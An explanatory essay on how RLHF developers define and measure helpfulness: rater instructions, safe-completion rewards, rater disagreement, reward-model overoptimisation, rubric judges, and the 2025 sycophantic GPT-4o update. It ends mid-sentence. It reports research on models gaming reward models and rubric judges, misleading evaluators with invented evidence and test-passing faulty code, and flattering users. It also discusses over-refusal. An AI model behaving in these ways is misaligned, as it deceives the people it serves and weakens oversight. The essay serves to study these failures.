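In an early Anthropic paper on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness "as they see fit". The crowdworkers asked a model for help with tasks such as editing documents or discussing plans, and at each step chose the "more helpful and honest" of two answers. If some valued short answers and others valued thorough ones, the reward model learned a mixture of those preferences.

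OpenAI told the labellers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to put helpfulness first when they judged the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model could therefore learn to give answers in training that would be rated lower in the evaluation.

A developer can also split quality into several attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) is an open dataset for training reward models. Its raters score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response earns the top mark for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request. Raters judge correctness by whether the response contains false information or leaves out details. A friendly, well-organised answer about a missed tablet could score high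 on helpfulness but low on correctness if it gets the dose wrong.

The rule for combining attributes is also part of the definition of helpfulness. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose preference data uses two such rules. In one task, annotators ranked four answers by correctness and helpfulness, and used other qualities such as fluency and safety only to separate similar answers. In another, they scored single answers from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, and the answer with the higher unweighted average became the preferred one.

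Suppose one answer scores 5 for correctness and helpfulness and 3 for everything else, while a second answer scores 3 for correctness and helpfulness and 5 for everything else. The first answer wins under the ranking rule, but the second wins under the rating rule because its average is 4.4 and the first answer's is 3.6. Kocoń and colleagues merged both kinds of data into one training set. They also had different annotators score the two answers in a rated pair, so an answer could lose only because its annotator was stricter.

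OpenAI and Anthropic now publish much longer descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should look beyond the literal request to the person's deeper goals and wellbeing, and should recognize that an unhelpful answer has downsides and isn't a safe default. Both documents leave a lot to judgement, so a company that trains on them still needs people or models to apply them to particular answers.

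### One request, two rankings

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the 2025 OpenAI paper, gives an example of a borderline request. Someone asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small amount of firework material from a distance. The person could be preparing a display, solving a physics exercise or building a weapon.

OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications but pointed to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

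The table shows invented scores for these two answers under two definitions of helpfulness. The first is the helpfulness attribute of *HelpSteer2*, and the second is OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies the helpfulness score $h$ by the safety score $s$.

| Answer | *HelpSteer2* helpfulness, 0 to 4 | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
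| No specifications, but standards and a checklist | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A rater who follows the first definition prefers the full answer because it does what the person asked, while training on the second definition rewards only the answer that withholds the details. A threshold can't resolve this conflict, since raising the minimum score under the first definition would push the model further towards the full answer.

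### From refusing to safe completion

OpenAI previously trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. The wording of a request could therefore matter more than the information in the answer. When the researchers asked o3 for the same firework details in slightly more suspicious language, it refused outright.

OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing once depended on whether the user sought advice or instructions, and now depends mainly on whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give a targeted, practical guide. The user's intent still matters to some extent, because the model should refuse anyone who clearly states a plan to cause harm, even if they ask only for general information.

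Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the reward $h \cdot s$.

A response can get a high helpfulness score $h$ by doing what the user asked, which the researchers call direct helpfulness, or by supporting the user's underlying goals and wellbeing, which they call indirect helpfulness.

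The credit given for indirect helpfulness affects how much risk the model takes. Suppose a detailed answer has $h = 1$ and a completely safe alternative has $s = 1$ and $h = 0.7$. The detailed answer gets a higher reward only if its safety score is above 0.7. If the grader gave the alternative just 0.2 for helpfulness, that cutoff would fall to 0.2. The credit for indirect helpfulness therefore works like a safety threshold, although nobody sets it as one. A narrower definition of helpfulness could make the model less safe even if the safety policy stayed the same.

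To test the whole approach, the researchers trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other safe-completion training, while the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four responses to each prompt.

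The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in detail. The two models were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The researchers report that safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. They found similar patterns when comparing o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways.

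This is good evidence that changing the criterion can change a model's behaviour. But the two smaller models differed in both training stages, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the formula $h \cdot s$ and how much from the new examples.

The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe responses. This is a sensible way to measure help within the safety rules, but it doesn't measure whether users got more help overall. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives full but unsafe answers to half of the dual-use prompts and refuses the rest. Its average then includes only the refusals, even though many users got exactly what they wanted.

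*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for improving refusals rather than replacing them. It adjusts the model's internal activations while the model writes, adding explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals without changing which requests it refuses. GPT-5's reply to the firework question counts as a better refusal under this approach, but as the most helpful answer allowed under OpenAI's.

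### One overall preference or two separate ones

When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a rater giving one overall preference must decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help becoming a serial killer. An answer that starts to give advice is more helpful in the narrow sense, but a refusal is less harmful.

The raters agreed less often on an overall ranking (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%). Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement on the overall ranking was about 12 percentage points better than chance, compared with 19 for helpfulness alone.

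The researchers then trained a model on the overall preferences with ordinary RLHF. It became notably more helpful than the starting model, but its harmlessness improved much less than with their own method. One explanation is that raters often let helpfulness decide their overall choice. But the researchers' method also used a separate cost model and a changing multiplier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what raters were asked. A cleaner test would be to train one model on the overall preferences and another on a fixed combination of the separate ones, with the same algorithm.

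Bai and colleagues found an even sharper conflict between the two criteria. In addition to collecting helpfulness data, they had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two. Preference models (their name for reward models) trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, which means they systematically gave the wrong answer a higher score. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, a preference model trained only on helpfulness data will tend to give the higher score to the answer with a plan.

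The difference carried over to the trained assistants. People could get harmful answers much more easily from assistants trained only for helpfulness than from those trained on both kinds of data, which were still very helpful.

Larger preference models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more accurate on both kinds of data at once, and the exact proportions of the mixture mattered much less for them. A small model may learn only a general tendency to comply or refuse, whereas a larger one can learn when each is appropriate. This suggests that some of the sensitivity found in small models may disappear with scale. Scale doesn't help with the firework request, though, because the right answer there depends on which of the two definitions is used.

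### When a new definition hardly matters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to predict all five *HelpSteer2* attributes, and another learned to predict only the helpfulness scores. The researchers tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses.

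| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The difference is small. Raters probably considered correctness and coherence when they scored helpfulness, so the other attributes may have added little. The form of the training loss mattered more in the same study. Among models trained from scratch on comparisons of the same responses, giving more weight to strong preferences raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7.

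This test measures how well reward models choose between existing responses. Policies trained against those reward models could differ more, because a policy can learn to write the kinds of answers that its reward model overrates.

Asking raters to compare two responses also reveals preferences that separate scores miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. For example, someone might give two recipes 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and still know which one they would rather cook from.

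### Whose ratings, and what to do when they disagree

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied several of these choices in one study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

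All the prompts were about gender, and many came from datasets designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes after being told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. These prompts are very different from everyday requests for help, so the amount of disagreement may not be typical.

The raters saw a definition of helpfulness that covered the "clarity, completeness, and relevance" of a response. They still gave different helpfulness scores to 86.2% of the responses, the highest rate of disagreement for any of the five qualities. This measure is strict, since "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different scores, but it shows that a short written definition doesn't make people judge responses the same way.

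Most of the disagreement about helpfulness wasn't between the social groups in the study. Gender, politics, ethnicity and country had no statistically significant effect on the helpfulness ratings. People aged 51 to 60 had 40.6% lower odds of giving a higher rating than people aged 18 to 30, but people over 60 didn't differ significantly from the youngest group. The groups differed more clearly on other qualities. For instance, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

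The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters each, on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings but not the helpfulness ratings. For most experiments they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

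In one experiment, only the method for handling disagreement among raters changed. The table illustrates each method with an example in which three people rate how strongly they agree that a response is toxic, giving scores of 2, 2 and 5 out of 5.

| Method | Ratings used in the example | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | −0.229 |
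| Majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 2 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | None | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as using only the responses on which everyone agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. That is probably part of the explanation, but the consensus method also left much less training data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only about 260 would have passed the consensus rule. A fair test would compare training on those 260 with training on a random sample of the same size from the other responses.

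Averaging and majority voting make a better comparison, because both produce one rating for each response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did. In the example, the majority vote discards the rating of the one person who found the response highly toxic, while averaging includes it and moves the result to neutral. The larger reduction in toxicity supports the researchers' view that minority judgements matter, at least for toxicity.

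We can't tell from these results which method makes a model more helpful, because a model that refused every request would have almost no toxicity but would be useless.

Other experiments in the study show how the effect of disagreement compares with that of other choices:

| What changed | Settings compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the ratings | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
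| Criterion | Toxicity or emotional awareness | 0.097 |
| Training method, with both criteria | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating or full consensus | 0.203 |

The criterion row comes closest to testing the definition directly. As expected, models trained on toxicity ratings became less toxic than models trained on emotional awareness ratings of the same pool of responses. But training for emotional awareness alone still reduced toxicity by about 0.146, well over half the effect of training for low toxicity. Both kinds of training improved emotional awareness by similar amounts, with no significant difference. The definitions overlapped enough that training for one quality also produced much of the improvement in the other.

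The figures for different rating scales have a problem similar to those for consensus. The researchers created the two-point scale by converting the original ratings and dropping the neutral ones. Some of the two-point scale's disadvantage may come from the missing data, and people might have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

The comparisons between groups of raters also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It scored models trained on White participants' ratings 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings. These differences may mean only that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like White and liberal participants do. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but this doesn't establish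 which models each group would have preferred. To find out, the researchers would have to show each group responses from both models.

### The case for one explicit definition

An explicit definition gives raters the same question to answer, and the results of Dai and colleagues suggest that a narrower question leads to more agreement. An explicit definition also makes the developer's decisions visible. If OpenAI states that a general overview of car theft is acceptable, critics can challenge the rule and testers can check whether the model follows it. Anthropic's 2022 instructions left each crowdworker free to decide what counted as helpful, so nobody could have said whether a long, cautious answer was a success or a failure.

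Mixed definitions can also conflict. In the Polish dataset, the ranking rule and the rating rule could favor opposite answers to similar prompts, and the model would then learn a compromise that nobody chose. A written priority, such as correctness before style, avoids this.

Some developers go further and remove disputed judgements. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each pair of responses, then dropped pairs where these three still differed widely or their average was close to zero. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Most of this increase comes directly from removing the disagreement, so it doesn't show that the raters understood the task better.

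Dropping close calls can also make the reward model less accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses that split raters evenly should have about the same score. If the developer removes such pairs, the reward model isn't trained to give them similar scores. It may score one response much higher for some irrelevant reason, and the policy will then learn to favour that response.

### The case for several definitions

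Ali and colleagues object that developers who fix a definition in advance may impose the values of a small group. They cite as an example the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper in which a model judges harmfulness by written principles. Their objection is stronger for detail and warmth, which people can reasonably want in different amounts, than for factual accuracy, because an answer that gives the wrong dose of tablets is wrong for everyone.

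Keeping all the ratings doesn't by itself solve this problem, because training can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. In the Bradley–Terry model the short answer then scores $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, more. If the reference model gives both equally often, the best policy has odds of

$$\frac{\pi(\text{short})}{\pi(\text{long})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

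With a KL weight $\beta$ of 1, the model gives the short answer 60% of the time, the same as the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the short answer more than 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer the long answer almost never get it, even though the developer included all their ratings.

Even a model that gave the short answer exactly 60% of the time would often give people the wrong one. They need a model that adapts to the person asking. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using the five *HelpSteer2* attributes to define many targets, such as a simple, brief answer or a complex, detailed one, and testing how well a model can move towards each. The attributes are useful for this even though combining them hardly changed the accuracy of a general reward model.

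Training a separate model for each social group would be a poor substitute, because members of the same group disagreed a great deal about toxicity in the study by Ali and colleagues. Agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer who knew someone's politics or ethnicity would therefore know fairly little about how that person would judge a particular response.

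A model that adapts to individuals by learning what each person likes from their reactions may learn to flatter them, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did. A developer could reduce this risk by letting people choose the length, tone and level of detail while applying the same standards of correctness and safety to everyone. The developer would still have to define explicitly what users may change, which is hard because those choices can affect safety. In the firework request, for example, the level of detail is what makes the answer dangerous.

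## How can a model meet its target without becoming more helpful?

A model can raise its helpfulness score without giving better answers. It can give answers that the reward model overrates, or answers that convince a person or satisfy a rubric without being right. When the target is an average, very good answers to some questions can also make up for terrible answers to others.

### Too much optimisation against a reward model

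The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

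They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

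$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

The table shows a best-of-$n$ curve with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and a proxy score that rises by one point for each unit of $d$. The number of samples, $n$, comes from the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$, $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

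| $d$ | Answers sampled | Proxy score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

A developer who required a proxy score of 3 would have to sample about 22,000 answers to each question, and the result would be no better than if they had sampled six.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then fit the results of a test with up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, at least when a model replaces the human raters.

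Larger proxies and more training data led to better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both.

A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the quality the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ did for a similar improvement, so a KL target that works for one method could be far too strict or too loose for the other.

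These experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up a question that the older study had left open, which is how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much the quality of possible answers varies, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, the developer could get more out of the data by letting the policy move further. If $K$ is above it, the data can't support any further gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3, the logarithm of 10.

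The largest possible gain therefore grows slowly with more data. If we set $p$ to 1 and let the policy move as far as the data allows, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises that gain by about 11%.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. So the returns to more data clearly diminish, but for that proxy the results barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas.

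Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and a model again took the place of people. They increased the amount of data by adding new prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so some of the benefit of more data may have come from a wider range of questions.

### What reward models pick up by accident

A score can rise without any gain in quality if the reward model has learned to reward something else. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this in an open-source reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and a positive tone, which the reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then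 used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

The reward model scored a harmless text 2.09 points higher than a harmful one. It also scored an eloquent text 0.81 points higher than a plain one, so a policy could gain reward just by writing more elegantly. Before it was trained on the Anthropic comparisons, the reward model added 1.40 points for eloquence and subtracted 0.85 points for harmlessness. The training therefore moved the scores in the right direction but didn't remove the bonus for style.

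In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the human rater had rejected, even after training on the same dataset. This includes 18% where the earlier version had also disagreed with the rater, and 8% where it had agreed but training reversed the order. In their abstract, Revel and colleagues describe the 26% as applying to parts of the dataset where a labelling model disagreed with people, but their results show that it is a share of all pairs.

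Some of the human choices are doubtful, so we can't conclude that the reward model is wrong about a quarter of all answers. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human rater 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model also agreed with the rater, but only 34% of the time when both versions disagreed. Either the raters made mistakes in those pairs, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias.

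The researchers also had a language model rewrite a 1% sample of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model then agreed with the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. When the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. The effect is small, but a policy can exploit such a bias thousands of times during training.

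The harm score can have similar problems. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the cost model Dai and colleagues used to limit average harm reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The reply is that this can't be done without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone get into government databases, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

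A policy trained against such a cost model could lower its harm score by avoiding these words, even in warnings that people need. It could also give harmful advice in bland language. Both are inferences from the examples, which don't show a policy learning to do either.

The same paper suggests that the training data is part of the problem. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so five answers give 5 labels and 10 comparisons. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons push the least safe one towards a higher harm score, possibly above zero.

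The researchers were promoting a rival cost model and chose the examples themselves, so we can't tell how common these errors are. The cost models agreed with most of the safety labels, so the errors may be fairly rare on ordinary answers, but training can make a model give the rare kinds of answers where they occur much more often.

### Convincing the rater

The reward model learns some mistakes from human raters. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers because they look thorough, the policy learns to write at length. Gao and colleagues mention that they had seen optimised models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The policy can also learn to flatter, since an answer that agrees with the user can please a rater more than one that points out an error.

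A developer who reads a few padded or flattering answers will probably notice the problem, but persuasive wrong answers are harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes them more common. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

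For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programs, they gave a reward for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people approved their answers more often.

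| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random between their two options. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't being careless.

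The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less often when arguing for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

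Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong forum page about the dispute, Wen defended the set-up as realistic.

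Chandna and colleagues describe the evidence for their critique as "not comprehensive", and they don't question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The error rates in the table still measure how people judged these particular models. But after the failed replication, we shouldn't treat them as an estimate of what a normal, correctly working RLHF run would produce.

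Wen and colleagues also report that when they rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the reward signal seems to matter a lot, whichever side is right about the bugs.

### Satisfying the rubric

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics to train models on tasks without a single correct answer. An LLM judge checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

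$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the judge rates the response as meeting criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

A rubric defines helpfulness more explicitly than a general preference does, but a policy can still exploit the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having two judges grade the same responses every 20 training steps. One is the judge used in training, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. If the training judge marks nine as met and the stronger judge marks only six, the model receives a reward of 0.9 for a response that deserves about 0.6. If the gap between the judges' scores widens during training, this suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge.

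*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which models exploited judges through flattery, needless length and self-praise. A response might, for instance, claim to be complete and carefully checked. The paper also introduces a test environment where researchers give the judge a known bias and watch whether the policy learns to exploit it. Knowing the bias in advance makes it easier to test detection methods, but this approach can't show how often such biases occur in ordinary judges.

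A better judge wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric may leave something out. A rubric for the question about the missed blood pressure tablet might have three criteria: the response asks which medicine it is, refers to the leaflet and explains when to ring a pharmacist. A response could do all three but add a page of irrelevant advice and a false claim about side effects, and even a perfectly accurate judge would have to give it full marks.

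*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the model it had started from. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged the responses as a whole without it. Typical rubrics reward a response for including things, so a model can score well while becoming less precise, less relevant or more long-winded. Using a stronger judge to check the rubric in training reduced the preference for the original model but didn't remove it.

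The judges without the rubric were also LLMs, which have their own biases. The reversal is still hard to dismiss, because judges of the same quality reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they had the rubric. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have seen an improvement.

### Passing on average

As earlier examples showed, a limit on the average can hide unsafe answers even if every score is accurate. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten prompts and requires an average harm score of at most −1, where anything above zero is unsafe. The model produces these answers, with invented scores:

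| Answers | Harm score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eight harmless answers to everyday questions | −4 | −32 |
| Two answers that give dangerous advice on medicines | 7 | 14 |
| All ten | −1.8 on average | −18 |

The model passes easily. If the scores work as Dai and colleagues intended, a score of 7 means a 99.9% chance that a rater would label the answer unsafe, so both of these answers are clear failures. They could get worse, up to a score of 11 each, before the average reached the limit.

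A floor on helpfulness has the same weakness. If eight answers score 4 and two score −4, the average of 2.4 is above a floor of 2, even though the eight good answers don't help the two people who got useless ones.

Further training may not fix this. While the average meets the limit, the Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero, and harm then has no effect on the reward. Even when the multiplier is positive, the constraint doesn't prioritize the dangerous answers. Lowering the harm scores of the eight safe answers by half a point each improves the average as much as lowering those of the two dangerous ones by two points each. If making safe answers slightly safer is easier, for example by adding disclaimers to a recipe, training can do that instead.

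In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in an average. They started with a model that already met the limit on average harm, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with that limit didn't make it any safer. When they instead penalised only the harm above zero, so that safe answers couldn't offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

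Peng and colleagues designed the second method themselves. A stricter average limit might also have helped, though it couldn't have ruled out dangerous answers.

A developer can find some of these failures by reporting the average harm score for each topic. In the example, the average for medical questions would be 7. This works only if the failures fall into a category that somebody thought to check.

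### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version.

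OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is much more detailed.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

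Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal gives a flattering answer one point less than an honest one, and that two changes each add 0.6 points for flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher. The flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher only when both changes are made, so testing them separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, including those of its behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it.

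OpenAI therefore had to choose between acting on the positive measurements and acting on the unease of a few testers. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI's checks covered hundreds of signals. But adding checks gives little extra protection if none of them tests for the behaviour that goes wrong.

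Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase that users could opt into. It also said it would revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

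OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This is weaker than the common claim that the thumbs-up button caused the problem. OpenAI also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs-up signal, which would have been the obvious way to measure its contribution.

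That the model learned to exploit people's liking for agreement, rather than becoming sycophantic for some other reason, is also an inference, but a reasonable one, because rewarding approval reinforces behavior that wins approval. Averaging the A/B test results may also have hidden failures. If most people enjoyed the new tone and a few got encouragement for a dangerous decision, the overall result could still have been positive, but OpenAI didn't report that this happened.

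### Why optimisation often helps first

A higher score can still reflect a real improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose substantially before it fell. Human judges found Dai and colleagues' final model much more helpful than the one they started with. OpenAI also had a good reason to include thumbs-down ratings, which usually mean that something went wrong. A developer who refused to optimise an imperfect score would miss these improvements.

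Gao and colleagues explain the rise and the fall by two different kinds of error. The milder kind is random noise. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

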